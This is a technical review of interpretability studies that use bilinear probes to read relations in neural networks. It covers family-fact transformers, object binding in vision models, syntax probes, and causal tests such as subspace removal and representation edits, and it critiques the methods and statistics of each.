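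The experimenters created 1,000 families of ten people, with 36 facts per family. Each fact was a short sentence such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall", meaning that Emily's husband is Curtis. The training data included all the facts for half the families. For each of the other families, it left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, which a model could infer from the facts about sons and daughters.

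The experimenters trained 27 models of about 206 million parameters from scratch, using nine strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every model learned the training facts perfectly. No model trained with weight decay below 1 could reliably infer the missing parents. With stronger weight decay, some runs inferred nearly all of them and others still failed. The experimenters selected two models for closer analysis, one that inferred more than 98% of the missing facts and one that inferred fewer than 40%.

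On families not used for fitting, the bilinear probe's accuracy in the successful model rose sharply in layers 6 to 9 and peaked above 95%. The affine map and the offset stayed near or below one third, the baseline for a probe that ignores the subject. In the model that could not infer parents, no probe showed consistent structure across relations, although the affine map did well on certain relations in a few such models.

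The training data contained complete facts for all the families used for probing. The 95% figure therefore applies to how the model stores facts it was taught in both directions, whereas the parents it can infer belong to the other half of the families. The study links storage to inference by comparing models, without probing the inferred facts.

The offset fails partly because of geometry. Two siblings have the same father, so if adding one offset to each child's vector gave exactly the father's vector, the siblings' vectors would have to be identical. The same problem affects mothers, sons and daughters, because each is the object for two subjects. Marriage and sibling relations are one-to-one in these families, so an offset could represent them, but the probe found one only for husbands and wives.

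### Transposing and multiplying relation matrices

If the fitted matrices represent relations, operations on them should correspond to logical operations. For example, suppose a child has the vector (1, 0, 0), her mother (0, 1, 0) and her father (0, 0, 1). With the score x^T M y, a 1 in row i and column j of M means that the relation holds with person i as the subject and person j as the object.

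| Matrix | Only non-zero entry | Accepted subject and object |
|---|---|---|
| M_mother | Row 1, column 2 | Child, mother |
| M_husband | Row 2, column 3 | Mother, father |
| M_mother M_husband | Row 1, column 3 | Child, father |
| Transpose of M_husband | Row 3, column 2 | Father, mother |

The product M_mother M_husband links the child to her mother's husband, giving the relation "father". Transposing M_husband gives the relation "wife". The order of multiplication matters, since M_husband M_mother is zero here. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* writes its products in this second order, which suits maps applied to column vectors but does not match its own score x^T M y.

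The experimenters tested four products and four transposes. In the successful model, both tests gave high accuracy, which peaked in the same middle layers as the bilinear probe's. In the other model, accuracy was low at every layer.

Composition is the more informative test, because an accurate matrix always has an accurate transpose, but the product of two accurate matrices can be inaccurate. Suppose two mothers' vectors have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5, while everyone else's vectors are perpendicular to theirs and to one another. With matrices that fit all the training pairs exactly, the product gives a child a score of 1.33 with her father and −0.67 with the other mother's husband, where a direct fit would give 1 and 0. Her father still ranks first, but the ranking could change if the mothers' vectors overlapped more and the fits were imperfect.

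The transposes tested were only those between husbands and wives and between brothers and sisters. Sibling relations are exact inverses here because every couple has one son and one daughter; two sisters would break the rule. The tests did not include the inverse that the models had to infer, from child to parent. It would need a sum of matrices, because a father's child may be a son or a daughter:

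M_father + M_mother = (M_son + M_daughter)^T.

This equation holds exactly for tables of true pairs. Testing it on matrices fitted separately to the four relations would be more relevant to the reversal curse.

### Editing a marriage

The experimenters then changed one fact in a trained model and checked whether related facts changed with it. They fine-tuned the output weights of one feed-forward block to change a woman's husband from B to B′, another member of the family. If the edit spread logically, the model would also name the woman as the wife of B′, and B′ as the father of her children. They made 50 such edits per model and repeated each at all 12 layers.

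Both kinds of model learned the new marriage almost perfectly. Only the models that could infer missing parents updated the related facts, and they also preserved unrelated facts better. The appendix describes B′ as a woman, which conflicts with tests that treat B′ as a husband and father, so anyone repeating the experiment would first need to decide how to choose B′.

Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy strongly predicted how well edits spread (R² = 0.939). But if the models mostly fall into two groups, one doing well on both measures and the other badly, R² will be high even if the measures are unrelated within each group. A simple test of inferring missing parents might predict the effect of edits equally well. Edits worked best at layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear probe did best. The researchers suggest that edits need to be made in layers where the network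 is still forming the structure.

### Whether the comparison favours the bilinear probe

The contrast between 95% and one third appears to show that the model's knowledge is bilinear and not linear. This does not follow, because

x^T M y = (M^T x)·y.

If the bilinear probe ranks the right person first, then the linear map M^T takes the subject's vector to an output whose dot product with that person's vector is the highest. A suitable linear map therefore exists, but computing the map from derivatives did not produce it. The methods differ in form, in how they obtain their parameters, and in what they predict.

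| | Affine map | Offset | Bilinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the parameters | Derivatives at ten facts | Average difference over the training facts | Ridge fit to a table of 1,250 by 1,250 people |
| Parameters per relation | 803,712 | 896 | 802,816 |
| Target | Final-layer vector just before the object's name | Object's vector in the same layer | Object's vector in the same layer |
| Uses false pairs | No | No | Yes |

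Estimating the affine map from 500 facts instead of ten did not improve it, so noise in the average does not explain its performance. However, averaging derivatives never uses the labels, regardless of the number of facts. Comparing the two methods on ten facts each would also be unfair, because the bilinear probe underfitted when it had too few examples.

The affine map's poor result is also consistent with how it performs on pretrained models. All eight family relations have people's names as objects, and Hernandez and colleagues' map did worst on that kind of answer. A comparison using capitals or sports might have had a different result.

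The design of the families could also explain why the bilinear probe succeeds. In every family, two pairs of grandparents each have a son and a daughter, and two of those children marry and have a son and a daughter of their own. Suppose a person's vector contained only codes for the family and for one of ten roles, such as "father's mother". A bilinear score could add one point if the family codes match and another if the two roles are those of a wife and husband. True pairs would score 2 and all others at most 1, including in new families. Transposes and products of the role tables would also pass the algebraic tests. The network would still have learned something about each person's place in the family, but a single-token readout could recover it.

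A matched comparison would fit the affine map by least squares to the same facts and vectors as the bilinear probe, and have both choose from the same list of people. It would score the affine map by dot product as well as by distance, because the bilinear probe uses dot products. Comparing low-rank versions of both matrices would show whether the result depends on the number of parameters. A comparison of what researchers can extract from the model without labels would pair the affine map with a relation matrix computed from second derivatives, like the one Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used for binding.

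The test would also need results for all 27 models, and families of different shapes so that a probe could not get the answers from a fixed table of roles. A useful control would replace each person's true partner with one chosen at random from the family members who could fill that role. The accuracy of a probe trained on these labels should fall to one third on new families. Each person's vector should come from text that does not state the fact being tested. In "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall", for example, attention can carry information about Emily to the end of Curtis's name, so a probe reading his vector there could find the link in the sentence itself.

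The experimenters describe their work as a proof of concept and leave open whether large pretrained models store facts in this way. Cao and colleagues' matrices for word meanings in LLaMA-3.1-8B scored much lower, but for a different kind of relation and on a stricter test. Rohweder and colleagues' data set includes 942 people with named fathers, for which their affine map reached 7.5%. A bilinear probe on the same OLMo vectors would be a direct test if it used only fathers whose names OLMo can produce and drew false pairs from people with the same surname. Without the surname condition, the probe could match many children to their fathers by name alone.

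## Comparing pairwise probes with single-token readouts

Every bilinear probe consists of linear readouts from single tokens, followed by a comparison. With M = U^T V, and u_i and v_i as the k rows of U and V, the score is

x^T M y = (Ux)·(Vy) = Σ (u_i·x)(v_i·y), for i from 1 to k.

A linear probe could compute each number u_i·x from the first token's representation alone, and each v_i·y from the second's. The pairwise probe only multiplies each u_i·x by the matching v_i·y and adds up the products.

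A successful bilinear probe shows that two tokens contain matching codes, but not that the network has compared them or stores the relation anywhere. Suppose every noun's vector records singular as 1 and plural as −1. The product of two nouns' values is 1 when they agree in number and −1 when they don't, so a rank-1 probe for "has the same number as" would be perfect even if the nouns came from different books and the network never processed them together. The word-meaning probe of Cao and colleagues is a real example, because the two nouns in each pair came from different sentences.

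### Reading the singular vectors

The entries of a fitted matrix seldom reveal what the probe compares. Suppose a probe for where people live has this relation matrix:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| x₂ | 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The singular value decomposition splits it into two terms, M = 3 p₁ q₁^T + 1 p₂ q₂^T, where

- p₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and q₁ = (0, 0, 1)
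- p₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and q₂ = (1, 0, 0).

Let Alice be (−0.2, 1.4, 0), Bob (−1.4, −0.2, 0), France (1, 0, 1) and Thailand (1, 0, −1). The middle columns below give each token's readouts along these directions.

| Token | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Alternative readout 1 | Alternative readout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Thailand | −1 | 1 | −3 | 4 |

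The score is three times the product of the first readouts plus the product of the second readouts. Alice with France and Bob with Thailand each score 4, and the swapped pairs each score −2. Only the first readouts distinguish the matching pairs from the swapped ones. The second readouts are the same for every token, so their product adds 1 to every pair's score, as would happen if p₂ detected people and q₂ detected countries.

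The last two columns use a different factorisation of the same matrix. For any invertible matrix R, replacing U with RU and V with (R⁻¹)^T V leaves M unchanged, so all four scores stay the same. Here the new directions are p₁ + p₂ and p₂ for people, and 3q₁ and q₂ − 3q₁ for countries, and the score is the plain dot product of the two readouts. But someone who looked only at the first alternative readout might conclude that it detects Alice, because Bob's value is 0.

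The singular value decomposition avoids this by requiring perpendicular directions of length 1. That fixes them up to a joint change of sign, unless two singular values are equal, in which case any joint rotation of their directions is just as valid. But a network's codes need not be perpendicular, so the space that the directions span is better supported than any one of them. Singular values alone also don't show how much a direction matters, since one with a value of 3 matters less than one with a value of 1 if the tokens barely differ along it. Ranking the terms by the singular value multiplied by the standard deviations of the two readouts is safer, and gives zero for the second term here.

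Matching codes also leave open how the network uses the relation. In the toy transformer of Minegishi and colleagues, where adding the vector f to an entity approximates its counterpart, a bilinear probe on the entity vectors reached 81.1% accuracy. The two descriptions are compatible. If z is some other entity,

x·(x + f) − x·(z + f) = ‖x‖² − x·z,

which is positive for vectors of equal length that point in different directions. An ordinary dot product then picks the right counterpart, and f cancels. Minegishi and colleagues also measured how strongly the fitted matrix interacts with f. The measure fell from 0.624 to 0.108 during training, as one would expect of a direction that all counterparts share.

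### Four ways to score two image patches

The clearest direct comparison between pairwise probes and single-token readouts comes from images. Li and colleagues used ADE20K, a set of photographs in which annotators outlined every object. Each image had 1,369 patches. In every pass through the data, the experimenters drew 64 patches per image at random and trained the pairwise probes to tell whether two patches lay on the same object. They compared these scores:

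- **Additive:** w·x + w·y + b, with the same weights for both patches.
- **Diagonal:** x^T W y + b, with W diagonal.
- **Low-rank symmetric:** x^T W₁^T S W₁ y + b, where S is diagonal with entries of 1 or −1.
- **Per-patch labels:** p·q, where p = softmax(Wx + b) and q = softmax(Wy + b) are each patch's probabilities over a fixed list of labels. One version used object classes such as "car", and another used numbered objects.

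The low-rank probe did best from the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards. Its score is the same whichever patch comes first, so it has no asymmetry like the one between query and key in attention, although Li and colleagues describe the sign changes in S as mirroring those two roles. Where S has an entry of −1, similar readouts in that row lower the score for the two patches being on one object.

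The table gives the low-rank probe's best accuracy for each model. Always answering "different" gives 72.6%.

| Model | How it was trained | Best accuracy | Depth of the best layer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Matching views of the same image | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | Same | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | Same | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | Same | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| ViT-L | Image labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
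| CLIP | Matching images to captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

A better baseline uses the distance between the patches, since nearby patches are more likely to share an object. Li and colleagues report 77.16% for this baseline. DINOv2-Large scores 13 points higher, while MAE scores slightly lower. MAE's weak result shows that the probe cannot learn the task from just any set of vectors.

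The additive probe was bound to do worse, but its accuracy measures how well a probe can do without comparing patches. Two patches of sky usually belong to the same object, while two patches from small items usually don't, so a probe that detects large background regions may beat 72.6%. The low-rank probe can also use this cue.

The diagonal probe performs worse than the low-rank one, but this shows only that the code is not aligned with the network's own coordinates. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the information is spread over many coordinates.

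The codes also change somewhat between layers. A probe that compared one patch's vector at layer 15 with another's at layer 18 reached 83.3%, compared with 89.0% and 90.1% when both vectors came from the same layer.

### Whether the identity probe was a fair rival

The informative comparison is with the probe that numbers the objects, because its form allows it to succeed. If each patch contained a readable label such as "object 3", this probe could read the label from both patches and check that they match. The low-rank probe performed better, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the relation is pairwise rather than derived from first assigning each patch to an object.

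The numbering of objects is arbitrary, since nothing in a photograph makes one car object 3 and another object 5. They handled this with Hungarian matching, which assigns the numbered slots to each image's annotated objects in whichever way gives the lowest total loss. But three differences still favoured the low-rank probe.

One difference between the probes is their training loss. The low-rank probe minimised its error on pairs, which is also what the comparison measures. The identity probe minimised a mixture of losses for detecting objects and reproducing their outlines, without any training on pairs.

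Multiplying probabilities also lowers the score when the slot assignment is uncertain. If two identical patches each have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three slots, their score is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would classify them as belonging to different objects.

The slots also divide the vector space the same way for every image. Suppose each object's patches carry an angle as their code, and each slot covers 60 degrees.

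| Two patches | Same object? | Same slot? | Cosine of the angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55° and 65° | yes | no | 0.98 |
| 5° and 55° | no | yes | 0.64 |

The slots get both pairs wrong. A bilinear score can compute the cosine, and with a threshold of 0.8 it gets both right. The bilinear score needs only the difference between the patches, while the identity probe requires each patch to fall in the correct region by itself.

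Li and colleagues give a related explanation, that turning continuous vectors into discrete labels discards information. If so, their result favours continuous codes over discrete ones. It is not evidence for "pairwise" over "pointwise", because both probes process each patch separately and then take a dot product. A fair comparison would train p·q on the same pairs with the same loss, give p and q as many entries as W₁ has rows, and choose the threshold for p·q on validation data, so that the probes differed only in the softmax.

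Badly chosen labels have misled researchers in a simpler setting. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% on a network trained on games of Othello, which might suggest a non-linear code. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the information was linearly readable, because linear probes succeed if the labels are "current player's" and "opponent's" instead of the colours.

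### How the score falls with distance

A probe can reach an overall accuracy of 90.2% and still perform poorly on same-object pairs, which matter most. Because only 27.4% of pairs lie on the same object, classifying 97% of the different-object pairs and 72% of the same-object pairs correctly would be enough.

Singal (2026), an independent researcher working alone, examined the same-object pairs separately in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*. Singal trained new probes on equal numbers of true and false pairs from DINOv2-Large and its successor DINOv3-Large, and measured how the probability of "same object" depends on the distance between the patches. These results are for DINOv3, with distance and object size measured in patches.

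| Distance | Objects of size 8–16 | Objects of size 64 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.50 |

Singal fitted the decline with

P = a e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance, λ the range over which the score falls, and c a floor. On COCO, another set of annotated photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43 for DINOv3. So every 5.5 patches, the part of the probability above the floor shrinks to 37% of its previous value. CLIP gave a similar curve. MAE's vectors held almost no signal to begin with.

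Accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for objects of 2–4 patches and 61.6% for those of 64 or more. Distance largely explains this gap, because large objects contain more distant pairs and the two columns above differ little at any given distance. Partly hidden objects had seemed easier by 8–10 points because they tend to be larger and more central, but this difference disappeared after matching for size.

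Singal treats the decline as a property of the network's vectors because it appeared with "linear, bilinear, and MLP" probes. The "linear" probe is w·(x ⊙ y) + b, where x ⊙ y multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so it is a diagonal bilinear score. None of the three probes is additive. The size of the decline also varied with the probe. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs was 0.19 for the full bilinear probe, 0.33 for the diagonal one and 0.44 for the MLP. In DINOv2, the full bilinear probe had the largest drop, also 0.44.

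All three probes could also have learned the decline from their training data. Pairs on the same object tend to be close together, and Singal balanced the training pairs by label but not by distance. Where the vectors encode position, as they do in most layers, a probe will learn to favour nearby pairs when the evidence about objects is uncertain. Training on true and false pairs with the same range of distances would remove the benefit of favouring nearby pairs.

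The floor is similarly ambiguous. Singal considers it the more surprising result, because nearness cannot explain why distant patches still match. But with balanced training data, a probability of 0.5 favors neither answer, and the floor on COCO is below that. The floor is evidence of a link that persists at a distance only if distant patches from different objects score even lower, and the curves cover only same-object pairs.

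#### Two chairs or one

The probes also correctly rejected pairs from two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, less often than pairs from objects of different classes, such as a chair and a table. The gap was 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, and it stayed near 13 after matching for distance or size. A classifier that only thresholds the cosine similarity between the network's own vectors had smaller gaps of 4.8 and 6.0 points.

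Singal concludes that the same-class effect goes beyond general similarity between vectors. But the probe may simply have learned to rely on class during training. Two patches of different classes almost never lie on the same object, so class is a strong cue, and a fitted matrix can give it more weight than cosine similarity does. Training on many same-class false pairs would show how far the gap can shrink.

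The class of a patch is a property of one token, so to the extent that a same-object probe relies on class, an ordinary classifier applied to each patch would work just as well. Li and colleagues found that their low-rank probe beat the class-label probe, so class does not explain the whole score, but the gap in Singal's results indicates that it still explains a good part of the score.

### Several objects in one summary vector

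A linear readout's failure can be more informative when it has only one token to read. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* tested DINOv2-Large's summary vector on images of coloured shapes. Eight colours and eight shapes gave 64 possible combinations, and each image contained 18 of them, drawn from six colours and six shapes. Each combination had its own probe to detect whether it was present, although the paper gives the number of probes as 49, which does not match the 64 combinations.

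Six colours and six shapes allow 36 combinations, of which half are present, so a probe given only a list of the colours and shapes in the image would be right 71.9% of the time, no better than always answering "absent". The table gives each probe's accuracy, calculated from the paper's error reductions, and how many of the possible 39.9 bits of information it recovered. The last column excludes information about which colours and shapes occur.

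| Probe | Accuracy | Bits recovered | Bits beyond colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 82.4% | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Quadratic, x^T W x + b | 89.6% | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Quadratic with shared colour and shape weights | 88.1% | 15.5 | about 10 |
| Deep network | 90.0% | 19.4 | 13.9 |

The number of bits recovered is a better measure than accuracy because each probe also received the correct answers for the combinations earlier in the list. The probe could infer something about the next combination from those answers, which raises accuracy without any information from the network. The total of 39.9 bits is the uncertainty that remains after making perfect use of those answers, so the bits recovered measure only what the summary vector adds. By that measure, the linear probes learned almost nothing about which colour went with which shape.

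Unlike the additive score for two patches, these linear probes could have succeeded. The network might have reserved a direction for "red circle" and another for "red square". Othello networks do something like this for the squares of the board, although the factored probes in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* needed only two numbers for each state of a square. One number was too few. In the summary vector, a probe has to multiply readouts together. The version with shared weights shows which ones, because its score,

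(U_colour x)·(V_shape x) + b,

compares a readout for the colour with a readout for the shape. It lost only 2.4 bits while using a sixth of the parameters.

The deep network used about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe and recovered 1.5 bits more, but it still missed more than half of the information. Most of that information was in the patches, since a probe that first selected relevant patches, averaged them and then applied a quadratic score recovered 36.8 of the 39.9 bits. Its selection nearly always centred on the object in question. A patch on a red circle can hold both "red" and "circle", so a probe that selects the right patch doesn't need to match features across tokens.

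### Telling an index from similarity

A bilinear probe can succeed because two tokens have similar content, are close together, share a continuous code, or carry the same discrete index. The following tests separate these explanations. They use images, but most have a counterpart in text.

The first step is to fit two simple baselines with the same score, one on the network's input embeddings, which contain content but little context, and one on the tokens' positions alone. If either comes close to the full probe, the result provides little evidence about objects or entities. The next step is to calculate the readouts along the strongest singular directions and check whether they follow class, position or neither.

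A test can put content and position in conflict by using two identical cars parked nose to tail and facing right. Car A runs from column 0 to column 10 of the patch grid, and car B from column 11 to column 21. The test compares the front of A with each of the two rears.

| What the probe responds to | Front of A, rear of A (10 columns apart) | Front of A, rear of B (1 column apart) |
|---|---|---|
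| Content | Same score | Same score |
| Position | Lower | Higher |
| A code for the object | Higher | Lower |

The interaction I is not enough for this purpose. Comparing corresponding patches on the two cars cancels their content, but a probe that only rewards nearness also passes. If its score is minus the squared distance, the true pairs score −100 each and the swapped pairs score −1 and −441, so I = −200 + 442 = 242. For this probe, I is always twice the squared distance between the cars, so it is positive wherever they are.

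Li and colleagues used four identical cars to study the code itself. They subtracted the vectors of one car's patches from those of the corresponding patches on the other three, and the differences formed three separate clusters. Content can't explain the clusters because the cars are identical. However, all the patches on a given car are displaced by the same amount from the corresponding patches on the first car, so vectors that encoded only position could form the same clusters.

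In a similar image with two identical cars, DINOv2-Large's middle layers kept the cars apart and its later layers merged them. Li and colleagues suggest that the network needs position to tell the cars apart and later discards it. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because the cars begin to merge after about layer 12, but position doesn't become much harder to read until layer 21. The probe's overall accuracy peaks at layer 18, after the merging has begun. For distinguishing individual objects, it is therefore better to choose a layer by the probe's performance on images with several objects of one class than by its overall accuracy.

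*The Binding Problem in Vision Models* proposes a test for features rather than patches, using pairs of images that contain the same features in different combinations, so that the answer can't be found from a list of features alone. Comparing an image with text also reduces the role of appearance. In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) looked for a binding index that an object in an image shares with the phrase describing it. Such a test still needs two red objects, because otherwise the word "red" and the red patches could match by content.

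**The code may drift within an object.** If the code is a discrete index, all patches of one object share it, so the probe's scores for pairs of those patches shouldn't depend on how far apart they are. A continuous code can change gradually along an object such as a bus. The probe might then link each patch to its neighbour but not link the two ends, which the test on triples from coreference would detect. Singal's curves look more like drift than an index. Repeating the measurement with training pairs matched for distance would show whether the drift is in the vectors or only in the probe.

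If a network assigns each object an index, a single-token readout should recover that index in new images. This requires training the readout on the same pairs as the bilinear probe and letting the numbering vary, as Hungarian matching does. If the readout then matches the bilinear probe, an index is the simpler explanation. If it fails while the bilinear probe still passes the test with the two cars, the code is probably continuous, and only the difference between two tokens has a fixed meaning. A code can also have both properties. Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors acted as an index when swapped between the people in a prompt, but mixtures of them also worked as new binding vectors.

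## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can find information that later layers do not use. The network uses a code only if changing it would change something the network computes later.

Suppose each vector stores the code for its pair twice, in coordinates 1 and 2. A bilinear probe that compares only coordinate 1 matches every person to the right country. The probe's accuracy would be the same whether the later layers compare coordinate 1, compare coordinate 2 or use neither.

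Researchers have used four kinds of test to check whether a model uses what a probe finds. From weakest to strongest, they compare probe accuracy with behaviour across models, correlate probe scores with attention weights, remove the subspace that the probe reads, and edit the vectors to flip one relation. The first two don't intervene on the network, so a common cause can produce a positive result even if the model doesn't use the relation.

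### Agreement with behaviour across models

If models rely on the syntax that probes find, models whose syntax trees are easier for probes to recover might also be better at grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models with three syntax probes: the structural probe, its orthogonal version and the head-word probe. They measured the models' grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets covering 13 grammatical phenomena. Each set has 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

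They also trained a control probe to recover how similar two words are in GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. The probe compared only words with the same part of speech, so its task had little to do with syntax. The table shows how well each probe's score predicted a model's overall BLiMP accuracy.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
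| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model whose structural probe scored 10 points higher was about 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP. The only statistically significant predictor was a control, and its effect was tiny.

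Of the 13 phenomena, the syntax probes significantly predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement, whether a word like "herself" matches the noun it refers to. The adjusted R² was 0.27 for the structural probe and 0.36 for the orthogonal one. But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well (0.30), so Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading much into a single correlation.

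They also compared the probe with the model on individual sentences. In the example above, a model needs to know that "prints" is the subject of "aggravate", so they tested whether the structural probe found that link. In three of four difficult test sets, most models and their probes were both right or both wrong on only about 40–60% of sentences. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often each was right. If the probe finds the link in 40% of sentences and the model is right in 90%, they can agree on at most 50%, even if the model is right every time the probe succeeds.

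The study does not support using probe accuracy to predict grammatical ability, but it cannot rule out a moderate relationship. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 across 32 models, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.57. A weak correlation also doesn't show that the models don't use syntax, because every model could rely on the syntax trees it encodes while differing in how easily a linear map recovers them. Agarwal and colleagues did no interventions.

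### Correlation with attention weights

Attention heads compare tokens with a bilinear score, so they could use the same information that a bilinear probe finds. Li and colleagues tested this in DINOv2-Large on an image of two identical red cars and a red boat. For each pair of patches, they compared the same-object probe's score at one layer with the attention weight at the next. They report correlations of 0.163 and 0.201 in the middle layers, so the probe's score accounted for about 3% and 4% of the variation in attention. They consider a modest correlation unsurprising because attention has many other functions.

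They conclude that the model uses the same-object signal to allocate attention, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. Two patches of one car are also close together and similar in colour, and either could raise both the probe's score and the attention weight. A better test would compare same-object and different-object pairs with similar content at equal distances, using more than one image. It would also help to examine each head's query–key score before the softmax, because the softmax makes each weight depend on every other patch.

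Li and colleagues also tried the next layer's query and key matrices as a ready-made probe, training only the constant b. The fitted probe did better. But the formula in their appendix puts a minus sign before the attention score, so a higher score would lower the predicted probability of "same object". If their code does the same, the comparison put the attention-based probe at an unfair disadvantage.

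### Removing the subspace that the probe reads

A bilinear score x^T M y depends on x only through M^T x, which is zero if x is perpendicular to every column of M. The probe therefore reads only the part of x that lies in M's column space, the space spanned by its columns. Likewise, it reads only the part of y that lies in the row space. The two spaces usually differ, so each token role needs its own removal:

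1. Fit a low-rank probe, or keep only the k strongest terms of the singular value decomposition M = P S Q^T. With a full-rank matrix, the column space is the entire vector space, so removing it would erase everything.
2. For each token in the first role, compute x′ = x − P P^T (x − μ_x), where μ_x is the average vector for that role. This replaces the part that the probe reads with its average value.
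3. For each token in the second role, compute y′ = y − Q Q^T (y − μ_y).
4. If a token can take either role, as most words can in a search for grammatical heads, remove the combined span of P and Q, which has up to 2k dimensions.
5. Run the remaining layers on the edited vectors and measure a behaviour that depends on the relation.
6. Train a new probe on the edited vectors. If it succeeds, some of the code has survived, and the new probe's subspaces need removing too.

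For a biaffine score, the weight vector a is added to the columns of P and c to those of Q, and both sets then need to be made orthonormal again. For a symmetric M, the two spaces are the same.

Editing one role is enough to disable the original probe, because M^T x′ equals M^T μ_x for every x, but the network may still be able to use the relation. If a question mentions Alice again, that mention may also carry her code, which the network can still match with the code at "France".

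In a two-dimensional example, let M be all zeros except for a 1 in the top right corner, so the score is x₁y₂. The column space of M is the first coordinate axis and the row space is the second. The representation of a person has the person's code in the first coordinate and their identity in the second, and the order is reversed for countries.

| Token | Original | Probed coordinate removed | Other coordinate removed |
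|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Bob | (−1, 4) | (0, 4) | (−1, 3) |
| France | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Thailand | (6, −1) | (6, 0) | (4, −1) |

Originally, Alice with France and Bob with Thailand each score 1, while the swapped pairs score −1. Removing the probed coordinates reduces all four scores to 0 and leaves every token's identity intact. Removing the other coordinates erases identity without changing any score. Someone who removed only the column space from every token would remove the wrong coordinates from the countries.

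#### The random subspace comparison

Deleting part of a vector can harm a network's performance whatever that part contains. The experiment therefore needs a control that removes a random subspace of the same rank from the same tokens at the same layer, repeated over several random draws. Only the extra damage from removing the probed subspace is evidence about the relation. A random 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space holds on average 1.6% of the squared length of any given direction, so removing it leaves the encoding of the relation almost intact.

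This comparison can still be too lenient. If the tokens vary more along the probe's directions than along random ones, removing the probe's directions moves the vectors further. A stricter comparison uses random directions that account for the same amount of variation as the probe's.

### Shuffling the object code in DINOv2

Li and colleagues altered, rather than deleted, the component that their probe reads. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they shuffled this component among the patches of an image, so that a patch of a car might receive the component from a patch of sky. In a second experiment, they used the annotators' outlines to move each patch's component towards the average for its object.

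They measured two kinds of segmentation. Semantic segmentation assigns each part of an image to a class, such as "car", while instance segmentation also separates one car from another. The first two rows give the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Measure | Unaltered | Half shuffled | All shuffled | Halfway to object average | Replaced by object average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
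| Semantic segmentation | 44.14 | 41.03 | 39.20 | 44.91 | 43.59 |
| Instance segmentation | 35.14 | 31.39 | 28.19 | 36.37 | 37.02 |
| Pretraining loss | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 | – | – |

The experimenters retrained the final segmentation classifiers after each alteration, so the drops do not come from old classifiers failing on unfamiliar vectors. The rise in pretraining loss is more direct evidence about the network itself, because measuring it involved no retraining.

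However, Li and colleagues do not report shuffling a random subspace of equal rank, so some or all of the damage might come from giving the later layers mismatched vectors. The shuffle also seems to have disturbed more than an object code, because the semantic segmentation score fell by 11% even though that task does not require telling two cars apart. The instance segmentation score fell by 20%, a larger drop that one would expect if the component also helps to separate objects.

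Instance segmentation improved with the object averages, which shows that the later layers and the new classifier can use information placed in this component. The improvement is weaker evidence that the network normally does so, because the correct segmentation came from the annotators' outlines. Li and colleagues list as a limitation that they do not establish a causal link between object binding and downstream performance.

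Li and colleagues define the component as Wx, the patch vector x multiplied by the probe's matrix W. Subtracting Wx from x removes a direction only if W has an eigenvalue of 1 there. With an eigenvalue of 3, a coordinate of 1 would become −2. Anyone repeating the experiment would do better to isolate the component with a projection such as P P^T.

### Flipping one relation

Removal can show that a behaviour depends on something in a subspace, but a targeted edit tests a more specific prediction. With a bilinear probe, the smallest suitable edit has a formula. Let the rows of C be the vectors M y_j, one for each candidate partner, so that Cx lists the scores of x with all of them. To change those scores by the amounts in δ, add

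Δx = C⁺δ,

where C⁺ is the pseudoinverse. Relations that should stay the same get a zero in δ. If the candidates' codes are not independent, the formula gives the closest achievable change.

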